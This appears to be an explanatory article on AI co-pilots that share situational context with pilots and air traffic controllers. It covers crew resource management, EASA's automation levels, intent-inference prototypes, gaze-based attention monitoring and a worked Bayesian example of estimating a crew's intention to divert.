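# AI Co-pilots That Share Context with Human Operators in Aviation and Other High-Stakes Work

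## What shared context means in a cockpit

An AI co-pilot is software that works beside a human operator on a task the human remains responsible for, such as flying an airliner, treating a patient or running a chemical plant. Some co-pilots wait for a request or an alarm and then return a finished suggestion. Others follow the work from the start and maintain, together with the operator, a picture of the situation, the goal and what each party is doing. This joint picture is called shared context. Aviation has the longest experience with it because airline crews have spent decades learning to maintain such a picture between two people and a growing amount of automation.

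A diversion, which is a landing somewhere other than the planned destination, shows the difference. On an imaginary flight from Athens to Munich, a line of thunderstorms moving east closes both Munich and Nuremberg, the alternate airport in the flight plan, an hour before arrival. The captain asks an autocomplete-style assistant for the nearest suitable airport, and it returns Salzburg. This answers the question correctly, since Salzburg is close and open and has a long enough runway, but it is a poor place to go because the storms will get there at about the same time as the aircraft.

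A shared-context assistant on the same flight has processed the weather reports since departure. Its fuel estimate includes the extra fuel burned on a detour over the Balkans. It also has a record of the pilots agreeing that if Munich closed, they would divert to Vienna because the airline has mechanics there. When Munich closes, the display already shows how much fuel would remain on arrival at Vienna, and Salzburg is crossed out with the reason beside it. Gathering such facts is much of the work of a diversion. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, says a crew needs 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport en route, considering fuel, runway, ground-handling contracts and the passengers' onward journeys.

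More context does not guarantee a better answer. If the software misinterpreted the conversation over Croatia, or the captain has since changed her mind, it will prepare in detail for the wrong airport.

### How two pilots share a flight

On each leg of an airline flight, one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path and speed, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring usually works the radio and reads the checklists, and also watches the instruments and the other pilot, calling out any deviation from what the two agreed. Captains and first officers commonly swap roles from one leg to the next. The split matters a good deal in a diversion, because one pilot has to keep flying while the other collects weather reports and talks to the airline.

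Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to work this way. Kirwan traces the need for it to two accidents, the Tenerife disaster of 1977 and the crash of United Airlines Flight 173 in 1978. The United crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while they dealt with a landing-gear problem, and ran out of fuel. All three crew members could see the fuel gauges. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not responding properly to the fuel level or to his colleagues' remarks about it. It also found that the other two had either not understood how serious the situation was or not communicated their concern successfully.

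Crew resource management (CRM) trains pilots to say things that may seem too obvious to say. The pilot flying states an intention before acting on it. When one pilot selects a new altitude, the other reads it back from the display. A pilot who hands over the controls says so, and the other confirms having taken them. Pilots voice doubts early and include a number if there is one ("we need to leave for Vienna by ten past"). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that cross-checks catch errors and also keep the checker aware of what the other pilot is doing. It makes this point in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), which sets out what the agency expects to ask of manufacturers before binding rules exist.

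Today's automation takes little part in this exchange. The autopilot holds a heading or altitude that the pilots select, or follows a stored route. The flight management system, the computer that stores the route, holds a database of airports and airways, calculates the path, and predicts the time and remaining fuel at each point along it. Many of these systems can also list the nearest airports. To go to Vienna, the crew enters the new destination, checks the route the system calculates, and lets the autopilot follow it. Neither device represents the crew's reasons for choosing Vienna or the first officer's doubts about it.

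### Situation awareness, mental models and common ground

Human factors researchers, who study how people work together and with equipment, have three concepts for what the pilots share with each other but not with the automation.

Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. On the Munich flight, perceiving means noticing the closure notice and the fuel quantity. Understanding means recognizing that the aircraft has enough fuel to reach Vienna with the required reserve, but not if it waits long over Munich first. Anticipating means expecting storms over Salzburg at the hour of landing. A pilot can manage the first level and miss the third, especially when busy. Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical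 limits on how much of the environment an operator can take in and interpret.

EASA uses the term "situation representation" for machines instead, expressly to avoid personifying the software. The definition has nearly the same structure. The system collects information on the state of the environment, the aircraft and the human user, and uses it to project the near future. To build an accurate representation in time, the system needs enough computing power and access to the relevant parameters for each set of tasks it may have, over a long enough period. Software can track far more parameters than a pilot can, so it must select what to present, and EASA asks for output that fits the phase of flight, the user's current task and any request from the user. The user's state is the hardest of these inputs to obtain because no sensor measures what a pilot is thinking.

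A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works and what it will do. Team members share one when their models agree well enough for them to coordinate. According to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, shared models act as templates that let people recognise the type of situation and respond with a matching pattern without discussing it. Teams without shared models have to talk much more to align their understanding, which time pressure or a crowded radio channel may make impossible.

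Cockpit automation has a poor record of sharing context with pilots. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) cites classic findings that flight management systems sometimes left airline pilots confused about what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. It also describes a case with worse consequences, in which ice builds up unevenly on the wings and the automation corrects for the lopsided lift without any indication to the crew. The pilots discover the problem only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, so they take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft lurches as they do. These findings are more than twenty years old and concern conventional software, with rules written by people. Pilots have less basis for a mental model of a system that learned its behaviour from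 data.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) propose a two-part remedy that they want designers to build in from the beginning. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next (observability), and they must be able to redirect it fluently when they see a need (directability). With observability alone, the crew would have known about the ice, but that would not have helped them much if they could only intervene by switching everything off.

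Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties to a joint task know they share. The idea comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation, and *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends it to teamwork in general. The paper's opening example comes from brain surgery. The senior anaesthetist had left the operating room during a quiet phase. The patient's heart rate dropped, and the resident corrected it and paged the senior anaesthetist, but the correction overshot, leaving the heart beating too fast. The senior anaesthetist returned, glanced at the monitors and remarked on the fast rate. The resident answered only that fast was better than slow. That was enough to correct the senior anaesthetist's reading of the monitors, and the two could start looking for the cause of the original drop.

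That short reply depended on several kinds of knowledge. Klein and colleagues distinguish what the parties bring with them (training, conventions, familiarity with each other), the public events of the task so far, and the task's current state. The monitors showed the senior anaesthetist the current state, and the resident's reply supplied the missing event. Klein and colleagues also insist that common ground is a process, not a condition in which everybody has the same data and goals. People test, update and repair their mutual understanding, and they do so more carefully when more is at stake.

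To work out what a machine would need in order to take part in joint activity, the *Ten Challenges* paper starts from four requirements for people. They must intend to work together, be predictable to one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground. The paper calls the intention to work together the Basic Compact. It is usually unspoken, and it includes a duty to repair misunderstandings and to give notice before dropping out. The automation that hid the ice dropped out without giving that notice.

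The ten challenges turn these requirements into demands on software. A machine "team player" has to:

- signal when it can no longer do its part
- model the other participants' intentions and progress
- behave predictably
- accept direction
- make its own status and intentions obvious
- interpret the signals people give about theirs
- negotiate goals when the situation changes
- plan in steps that stay open to revision
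- help direct attention to what matters
- keep down the time and effort that coordination costs everybody

Some of these requirements conflict. An assistant that adapts to a captain's working style becomes harder for the captain to predict, and Klein, Woods and colleagues expect operators to respond by adapting less themselves. Directing attention is also difficult. Engineers usually set an alarm to go off at a fixed threshold, but in practice these alarms tend to go off either too early, producing many needless warnings, or too late to help.

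"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" concluded in 2004 that no current or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other. At best, a machine might one day join a team as a small child or a novice does, taking language literally and anticipating poorly. Language models now handle language better than that. But the compact also includes a duty to give notice before failing, which requires software to detect its own limits, and fluency does not give it that ability.

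### EASA's levels, and the line between cooperation and collaboration

Regulators need a scale on which to place applicants, and the European one runs from Level 0 to Level 3. Issue 2 of the concept paper defines Levels 1 to 3. Level 0 appears in EASA's (2026) summary for a September conference of civil aviation authorities. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the Munich flight as an illustration.

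| Level | What the AI-based system does | User's authority | On the diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision | No decision involved | Sorts incoming weather data in the background |
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports the user in taking in and analysing information | Full | Draws the storms' predicted track on the map |
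| 1B: human assistance | Supports the user's choice between options | Full | Offers Vienna and Salzburg, with the fuel for each |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out pre-assigned tasks toward the user's goal, under the user's direction | Full | Sets up the new route once the crew picks Vienna |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts on some tasks under supervision, toward a shared goal | Partial | Replans the descent while the pilot flies, and takes over the radio when the pilot is busy |
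| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a human who can override when alerted | Limited | Diverts by itself while a remote operator stands by |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | Diverts by itself |

The scale is based on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. One of EASA's examples of Level 1B is a suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends, much like an autocomplete suggestion.

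At both sublevels of Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, and the pilot can intervene in every action. The sublevels differ in whose goal the pilot and system work toward, who divides the work, and how much the two must communicate.

In cooperation (2A), the system helps the user reach the user's own goal. The designers decide in advance which tasks the system performs, and the system reports what it has done. EASA's examples include an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach after the pilot decides to land. Cooperation does not involve shared situation awareness, and EASA does not regard communication as a paramount capability for it. Kirwan describes an experimental assistant in an airport control tower that reorders the queue of arriving and departing aircraft and applies the new order after a short interval unless the controller objects.

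Collaboration (2B) starts from a goal that human and machine share. The system must be able to share situation awareness with the user, and the two must be able to change strategy and reassign tasks during the work. In EASA's example, the goal is to manage the flight profile and the task is to descend. The system controls speed, including throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and keeps off the throttles. Each task belongs to one party at a time, but it can be reassigned. A pilot might hand over all radio communication for the rest of the flight, or ask the system to do a single check during a busy radio call. The full list of tasks the system may ever hold, which EASA calls the allocation scheme, stays fixed at both sublevels. The allocation pattern, meaning who holds which task at a given moment, becomes dynamic at 2B.

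Communication becomes essential at this point because the division of work is no longer fixed and learned once in training. It can change in mid-descent, when a missed message may leave both parties, or neither, managing the speed. EASA therefore asks that human and system each have knowledge of the other's level of situation awareness whenever tasks are reassigned in real time. Kirwan places the break with existing cockpit automation at the same point, between 2A and 2B, and reported in 2025 that no AI-based system in civil aviation yet shared tasks, negotiated and acted on its own initiative.

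Issue 2 uses "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2, so a product described that way may have no shared situation awareness. When EASA (2026) announced the proposed Issue 3 in June, it called Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". According to a blog post on the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the agency now uses "teaming" only for 2B.

EASA's scale also combines authority and context at Level 2B, although the two are different. The shared-context assistant on the Munich flight follows the weather, the fuel and the crew's plan, but it only advises. Judged by who decides and acts, it looks like Level 1B, the same as the radio-frequency suggestion. Kirwan rates COMBI, a prototype that proposes diversion airports and leaves the choice to the crew, between 2A and 2B because the pilots can question its selection and negotiate with it to some degree. Both classifications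 are defensible, so an EASA level is a good guide to what a system may do without permission but a weaker guide to how much of the task it follows.

### Data, pictures and mutual knowledge

A manufacturer may say that an assistant shares context when it only has a data connection. Having access to the data, understanding the situation as the operator does, and each party knowing what the other knows are three different things. On the Munich flight, the assistant can have the first without the other two.

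Suppose the assistant and the crew receive the same weather reports and fuel readings. A controller tells the crew by radio that Munich expects to reopen within the hour, and the captain decides to carry on toward it. The assistant has no radio feed, so it still has Vienna as the destination and keeps preparing the arrival there. The assistant and the captain are working toward different destinations even though every number on their displays matches. Connecting the assistant to the radio would fix this mismatch, but it would not show how much weight the captain gives to a controller's forecast, which is also part of her picture of the situation.

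Now suppose the captain's and the assistant's pictures do match, with Vienna as the goal and the same figure for fuel on arrival. The captain still can't tell whether the assistant's figure allows for the detour over the Balkans. She can recalculate it, which wastes the assistant's help, or assume the detour is included, which is safe only if she happens to be right. The assistant also has no indication of whether she has noticed the storms heading for Salzburg. It may interrupt a radio call to warn her of something she saw ten minutes ago, or hold back a warning she needs.

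Klein, Woods and colleagues saw this problem at an army exercise. A critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander was not sure that one staff member had seen it, and the display gave no way to check. Everyone had the same data, and quite possibly the same understanding of the situation, but the commander still had to do an aide's job and telephone the staff member to find out.

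Closing that gap requires an exchange in which the assistant shows the fuel figure with the detour marked as included, the captain reads it back or acknowledges it, and the software records her response and removes the reminder. If she reads back an old figure, the error is revealed while there is time to fix it. Such exchanges take seconds and attention, and a crew can't confirm every item on every display, so designers have to reserve them for the few facts that determine the decision.

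A captain and an AI assistant can know each other's picture of the situation and still disagree. EASA asks that the shared picture reflect the user's, and that the system be able to change its own representation when the user requests it. It also asks that the system detect a poor plan, propose a better one and give reasons. The software can do all of this only if it keeps its record of the captain's picture separate from its own estimate. If she expects Munich to reopen but the forecast suggests it won't, an assistant that has replaced its estimate with hers has no basis for warning her while the aircraft can still reach Vienna.

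## Inferring the crew's intentions and attention

Pilots don't announce every intention, so an assistant that tracks the captain's understanding of the situation has to rely on indirect evidence. On the Munich flight, the software has to infer the captain's decision to prepare for Vienna from her entries in the flight management system, her radio calls and where she looks. Human factors researchers use the term "intent inference" for estimating what an operator is trying to do from actions, communications and the state of the task.

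### From cockpit data to an estimate

Most systems follow roughly the same sequence. They collect data on the aircraft and the crew, match the data to a model of the task, and estimate which part of the task the crew is doing or about to start. Then they compare the crew's next actions with the ones the estimate predicts. Every kind of data leaves some uncertainty about what the crew intends or is attending to, as the Munich flight illustrates.

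| Input | What it might show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft state | The aircraft has slowed and is burning less fuel | Whether the crew is saving fuel or obeying a speed instruction |
| Flight plan | Munich is still the destination | Whether the crew has changed its mind and not yet typed it in |
| Radio | A controller expects Munich to reopen within the hour | How much the captain trusts that forecast |
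| Control actions | The first officer has opened the arrival page for Vienna | Whether this is a plan or a precaution |
| Gaze | The captain's eyes rested on the fuel figure | Whether she took it in |
| Physiology | Her heart rate has risen | Whether the cause is the weather, the workload or the coffee |

Radio exchanges contain the most explicit statements of intent, but software can use them only if it recognises speech reliably. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested an assistant called AIR-DA, which tracks the pilot's communication with air traffic control during taxi and takeoff and supports the pilot with the resulting instructions and clearances. Pilots flew three scenarios, each once with the assistant and once without.

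The software uses a model of the task to interpret the data. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes an elaborate one from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army research programme for a future attack and scout helicopter. Its "task network" contained every task a crew could perform in the aircraft and the alternative ways of performing each one. Before takeoff, the network incorporated the mission plan. In flight, pilots' actions or outside events triggered conditions that marked each task as started or finished, so the software always had a current list of active, expected and completed tasks.

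A separate component, the Crew Intent Estimator, checked whether the pilots were still following that plan. In Miller's example, the helicopter came under small-arms fire, which its sensors could not detect. The pilot would swerve, swing the weapons round and start talking on the radio. That pattern matched a stored template for meeting an enemy, so the estimator could add the task "actions on contact" to the network. The displays then changed to suit the new task, replacing navigation symbols on the map with threat symbols.

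Comparing expected with observed behaviour makes such software useful, but it can also make it a nuisance. If the software estimates that the crew intends to divert to Vienna and the crew starts descending toward Munich, somebody may have made a mistake, or the crew may have changed its mind. The actions look the same in both cases, but a mistake calls for a warning, while after a change of mind the software should update its record without issuing one.

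### Pilot's Associate and CASSY

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Program in 1983 partly to develop a Pilot's Associate that would help with all decision-making and planning in the cockpit, according to Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025). DARPA and the US Air Force worked on it from 1986 to 1992. According to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009), the software analysed the aircraft's systems and surroundings and used the analysis to make tactical and mission recommendations in real time. The prototypes ran in ground simulators.

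The Army's helicopter version built on this work under a five-year, $80 million contract and produced better evidence of what pilots thought of it. In early 1998, four two-person crews flew it in Boeing's simulator in Mesa, Arizona. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more. They had the associate in half of them and the same advanced sensors and communications without it in the other half. Average workload on a standard questionnaire was 46 points with the associate and 57 without it.

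The pilots also rated how often the intent estimator was right and wrong on a five-point scale. On average, they gave it 4.15 ("frequently") for recognising when they meant to respond to a threat, and 2.40 (between "seldom" and "now and then") for triggering falsely when they meant to fly on past it. They tolerated these errors, and Miller suggests that a simple display may have helped. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel showed the software's estimate of the mission phase, the pilot's task, the copilot's task and its own task, and a pilot who disagreed could press a button to correct it. The crews could also turn off any of the automatic display changes, but all eight pilots left them on throughout the full missions.

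These are the opinions of eight pilots, and they cover only part of the planned design. The simulation included intent estimation for only one task (responding to a threat), and the team left out automatic task allocation for lack of time and money. The workload figure is for the whole associate, so nobody can tell from it how much the intent estimator contributed.

Reiner Onken's group at the German armed forces university in Munich developed CASSY in the 1990s. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), in their review *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, write that CASSY monitored the task's progress, inferred the pilots' intentions and looked for inconsistencies between their actions and the demands of the situation. When it found one, it could issue an alert, propose a correction or start a dialogue. Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, reports extensive simulator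 tests of CASSY, followed by successful trials aboard ATTAS, DLR's research aircraft.

Its successor, CAMA, applied the same approach to military transport flights. In *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA)*, Lenz and Onken expected new information technology to overload pilots, whose abilities had not changed. CAMA's functions included recognising the crew's intentions and errors, either of which could explain a departure from the plan.

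None of these systems became standard cockpit equipment. DARPA wanted to integrate everything in one system, but the technology of the 1980s wasn't ready, and researchers went back to working on speech, planning and image understanding separately. The work of encoding the knowledge was probably another obstacle, because somebody had to write down every task, trigger and alternative for one aircraft and one kind of mission, and keep it all current. Miller points out that Army helicopter flying suited the approach because commanders had thought out the procedures exhaustively and trained the pilots in them. A model built this way is little help when a crew does something sensible that nobody wrote down.

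### MITRE's Digital Copilot

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed a much smaller system called Digital Copilot, which runs on a tablet and serves private pilots who fly alone. Lindblad writes in *Safer Solo Skies* that there are about 450,000 such pilots a year in the United States and that flying alone can be three times as risky as flying with someone else. The software uses algorithms to infer the pilot's intent, along with speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and has no access to the controls.

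Many of the AI co-pilot's tasks are simple. It reads a checklist aloud, waiting for the pilot to confirm each item, and can call out how much runway is left during takeoff. A pilot can ask it for the tower's frequency instead of looking down at a chart, or ask for a reminder 20 miles from the destination. It is also supposed to infer the pilot's intentions so that it can offer help at the right time. For example, an aircraft that is descending and lined up with a runway is very likely about to land, so the software can offer landing information without being asked. If the guess is wrong, the pilot hears information she didn't need.

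MITRE's researchers held brainstorming sessions with pilots of varying experience, then built algorithms for the highest-ranked ideas. Pilots tried these in airliner and light-aircraft simulators. They flew once to learn the system and give feedback, and again to assess whether it eased their workload. The team also flew the system in a Cessna 172. By September 2016 the results had not shown a clear safety benefit from any particular feature, according to 50SKYSHADES's *Digital Copilot Designed to Improve Single-Pilot Safety*, and the team hoped to measure one in the following fiscal year. This early result, from a prototype about a year old, is still a reason not to treat the accident figures for solo flying as evidence for the software.

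### A worked example

Intent estimates are usually probabilities, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to update them. Suppose that, with storms near Munich, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.1 that the crew is preparing to divert. The first officer then checks the weather at an alternate airport. Crews preparing to divert do this with probability 0.6 in the relevant stretch of the flight, and other crews with probability 0.1. The updated probability is the share of all weather checks that come from diverting crews:

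P(diverting | weather check) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

Next, the captain recalculates the fuel. Diverting crews do so with probability 0.5 and others with probability 0.1. The 0.4 now serves as the starting point:

P(diverting | both actions) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.20 / 0.26 ≈ 0.77

Two ordinary actions have raised the estimate from one in ten to more than three in four. That might be enough to prepare a page on Vienna, but it is far from enough to change the route.

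The second step assumes that the two actions are independent given the crew's intention. Among crews who are not diverting, for example, those who have checked the weather should be no more likely than the rest to recalculate the fuel. This assumption is often false. If an airline trains its crews to do the two checks together, a crew that isn't diverting may follow the weather check with a fuel calculation half the time. The second action then has a probability of 0.5 under both explanations and carries no information, so the right answer stays at 0.4, and the software gets a different answer because it counts the same evidence twice.

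A wrong task model does more damage. The calculation above allows only for diverting or not diverting, but a crew that intends to circle near Munich until the storms pass also needs to know the weather elsewhere and the fuel remaining. Suppose the true starting probabilities are 0.1 for diverting, 0.2 for waiting and 0.7 for carrying on as planned, and that a waiting crew makes both checks as readily as a diverting one. After the two checks, the probability of diverting is about 0.31 and the probability of waiting is about 0.62. An assistant without "waiting" in its task model would report a 0.77 probability of diverting, even though the crew was twice as likely to be waiting. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because a waiting crew would produce it as readily as a diverting one.

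The estimate also depends on the starting probability. On a clear day, when that probability is 0.01, the same two actions raise the estimate to only 0.23.

Real software also has to allow for intentions that change. A hidden Markov model does this by treating the intention as an unseen state that has some probability of switching at each step, and the visible actions as evidence about that state. *Aircraft Pilot Intention Recognition for Advanced Cockpit Assistance Systems* describes how the European project A-PiMod used such a model to infer the pilots' most probable current intention, after training it on recordings of pilots operating cockpit systems in a flight simulator. Measured frequencies are better than invented ones like the 0.6 above, but they may not carry over to normal flights, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong and probably check their alternates sooner.

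Another method is to model how pilots decide. Causse and colleagues describe a prototype called the Cognitive Shadow, which learned from three experienced pilots as they decided, based on 15 variables, whether to continue or abandon unstable approaches in a simulator. Models of the individual pilots predicted their choices about 89% of the time, and a group model did so every time. The software alerts a pilot whose choice differs from the prediction. Three pilots are too few to show how well the software would work for others, and a pilot who departs from habit may have a good reason.

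### Following the controller as well as the traffic

Air traffic control offers a cleaner test of whether a machine can match a professional's situation awareness, because radar and flight plans already capture most of the situation as data. The AISA project set out to give software the situation awareness of controllers who handle cruising aircraft. It ran from June 2020 to November 2022, funded by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research.

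AISA's system stored the traffic situation as a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which aircraft is on which route at what level. A reasoning engine applied rules to these facts, and three machine-learning modules handled questions the rules could not answer, such as where an aircraft will be in a few minutes and whether two aircraft will come too close. Together they let the system draw conclusions about several aircraft at once and show the reasoning behind them.

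In simulations at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, the project compared licensed controllers' situation awareness with the machine's. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the two were comparable and that the system automated 80% of the monitoring tasks the project had selected. With enough training data, the learning modules predicted all the possible conflicts in which aircraft would breach the minimum horizontal separation, and nearly all of those within ten nautical miles.

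The 80% is a share of the tasks that the project had picked as the most basic and useful, not of a controller's whole job. Some controllers also found the prototype difficult to work with. It had only a rudimentary interface and spoke its findings aloud on top of the pilots' radio calls. The project concluded that the system needed a filter to select what was worth telling controllers. Building that filter requires estimating what the controller already knows, but AISA had modelled only the traffic.

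AISA's successor, AWARE, is trying to fill this gap. *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness*, from the European Commission's research service CORDIS, says that machines "lack the understanding of what the humans are doing". AWARE plans to infer a controller's goals from her eye movements and her actions at the workstation. If she opens the data for two converging aircraft and looks back and forth between them, she is probably working on that conflict and doesn't need an alert about it. The system is also meant to detect when a controller has lost track of the traffic and help her recover.

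In the year to May 2025, AWARE completed its operating concept, redesigned the architecture and began connecting the system to Polaris, a real air traffic management system. The method for tracking attention and intent was still in development, and the experiments to collect data for it had not yet been run.

### Tracking where the pilot looks

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where a person is looking, many times a second. To judge attention from these estimates, the software has to compare them with a standard, and designers have chosen quite different standards.

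FETA, a system from Toulouse that Causse and colleagues review, compares a pilot's eye movements with those of 16 experienced airline pilots recorded during simulated approaches and landings. If the pilot neglects the airspeed indicator for much longer than this group did, a voice says "check speed". Five professional pilots who tried FETA in an Airbus A320 simulator looked more at the instruments named in the alerts, but their flying did not consistently improve. The alerts slightly increased workload and speed errors in easy scenarios and tended to improve heading accuracy in harder ones.

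A lightning strike or a sudden failure can startle a pilot badly enough to disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024) designed an assistant for a single pilot that would detect the startle, help the pilot calm down and direct attention to instruments the pilot may have missed. They had not built the detector when they tested the prototype, so an experimenter played that part. Causse and colleagues still listed automatic startle detection as future work in 2025.

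FOCUS did include the attention function, which scores each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude, by how long ago the pilot last looked at it, how important it is and how fast it is changing. When the score falls below a threshold, a coloured box appears around the parameter on the display, and if the score keeps falling, the box changes from a caution to a warning. A glance at the instrument removes the box. The pilot can also see an overall score on a tablet beside the seat. To reduce stress, the cockpit lights brighten and dim in a ten-second cycle that the pilot can breathe along with, and a wristband vibrates 60 times a minute like a calm heartbeat.

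Five qualified pilots tested FOCUS alone in an A320 simulator. All five flew an approach on which lightning struck the aircraft and the automation disconnected. Three also flew a takeoff on which the cargo shifted and pitched the nose up. The lightning startled and surprised the pilots as intended, with average ratings of 7.0 and 7.6 out of 10. Pilots rated the attention support 3.85 out of 5 on average, and one said he had missed a change in speed until the assistant pointed it out. None noticed the wristband during the exercise, and several had no attention to spare for breathing. They were unsure whether the assistant helped with startle itself. Nobody flew the scenarios without FOCUS for comparison, so the trial supports the claim that pilots liked parts of it, but not that it improved their flying.

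Air-Guardian, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares the pilot's attention with that of a neural network that can itself fly the aircraft. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained the network to imitate two hours of expert flying through a simulated canyon. An algorithm called VisualBackProp maps the network's "attention" by calculating how much each part of the image contributes to its steering. An eye tracker provides the equivalent map for the pilot.

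The system reduces each map to a single point, its weighted centre:

d = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of a pixel and wᵢ is its weight in the map. If the distance between the pilot's centre and the guardian's centre exceeds a threshold, a switch I takes the value 1. Otherwise it is 0 and the pilot flies. (The inequality printed in the paper runs the other way round, but the text and the reported behaviour both require this direction.) The system then chooses the control input u that minimises

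Σ ( ‖u − u_pilot‖ + I · ‖u − u_guardian‖ )

over the next few time steps, with an adjustable weight on each term and within the limits of how the aircraft can move. When I is 0, only the pilot's input counts. When I is 1, the result moves toward the guardian's input, and in the simulator tests the guardian took over completely.

Six people untrained in the task flew the canyon with a joystick, ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. With the guardian, the collision rate fell from 46% to 23%. In a second experiment, six people steered a real drone toward a red camping chair, each flying eight times with the guardian and eight without. With the guardian, the largest deviation from a straight path fell by about a sixth and the top speed by about 30%. For the reported drone results, the "pilot's attention" came from a network that imitated a pilot, not from an eye tracker.

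Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because their guardian was no better than a professional pilot. This makes the result harder to interpret, because collisions should fall if a better flyer takes the controls part of the time, regardless of what triggers the takeover. The experiment compared flights with and without the guardian, so it can't show how much of the gain came from comparing attention. A guardian that took over equally often but at random moments would have been a useful control.

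Representing attention as a single point is a further weakness. A pilot who looks alternately at a rock on the left and a rock on the right has the same attention centre as a pilot who stares straight ahead and sees neither. Yin and colleagues defend the measure by saying that their type of network tends to highlight only the goal, and they accept that other networks would need more features. They also concede a more basic gap. If the pilot and guardian look at the same place, the guardian does not check what the pilot is doing, so a pilot can look at the obstacle and still fly into it.

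### From looking to understanding

All these systems treat a look as a sign of awareness, but in Endsley's terms it is at best evidence of perception, the lowest of the three levels. A captain can look at the fuel figure while thinking about the radio call, or read it correctly and not realize that it rules out waiting over Munich.

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) shows both the value of gaze data and this limit. In the experiment, 25 military students each commanded a simulated mission in which drones searched for missiles along a convoy's route. If something important changed and the commander did not look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds, the system added a message, a colour change or a blinking box. Commanders performed significantly better with these cues. However, longer and more frequent looks at the critical areas were associated with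 worse performance, possibly because people stare at what they can't work out. A system that treated long looks as a sign of good awareness would have rated the worse-performing commanders higher.

Most participants (88%) did not notice the cues. Jei and colleagues consider this an advantage, because loud cues annoy and can distract people. But it also means that most commanders did not know when the system had judged them inattentive, so they could not correct it.

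*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested a larger set of six sensors. (This is Tristan Endsley, not the author of the three-level theory.) Thirty-one participants, seven of whom had flown an aircraft, worked through a NASA simulation in which they monitored gauges, tracked a target when the autopilot failed, answered radio calls and balanced fuel between tanks. The sensors recorded eye movements, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, electrical activity in the brain (EEG) and blood oxygen in the front of the brain (fNIRS). Twelve times in 24 minutes, the screen went blank and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. A first-level question might be whether a pump was on, a second-level question whether a tank's level was rising, and a third-level question whether it would fall below its limit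 in the next 30 seconds.

Smith and colleagues then predicted the scores from the sensor data. They report Q², which measures how much of the variation a model predicts in data held back from training. Q² is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Anticipation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six sensors, one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
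| All six sensors, a model for each, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Eye tracking only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The signals contain information about comprehension. When Smith and colleagues shuffled the comprehension scores so they no longer matched the recordings, none of the 50 shuffled versions did as well as the real one. But eye tracking alone accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in comprehension, and the model that combines all six sensors accounts for none of it. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are good enough yet for real-time use.

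Conditions in a cockpit would be harder. Every participant had data in both the training and test sets, so the scores do not show how well a model would work on a pilot it had no data from. Each score was an average over three consecutive trials, or about six minutes of work. The models also predict overall awareness, while the assistant on the Munich flight needs to know whether the captain has noticed the storms heading for Salzburg before she decides. It can't determine that from an overall score of "fairly aware", but it could find out by asking her.

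EEG was the most useful sensor overall but is among the least practical. The electrodes in this study needed gel, took longer to fit than most of the other equipment and were easily disturbed by movement. According to CORDIS, a European project on monitoring pilots for incapacitation chose to measure mental fatigue and, in its first reporting period, reviewed the literature on eye tracking, EEG and fNIRS and discussed each method's limits in a cockpit.

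### False alarms and objections to monitoring

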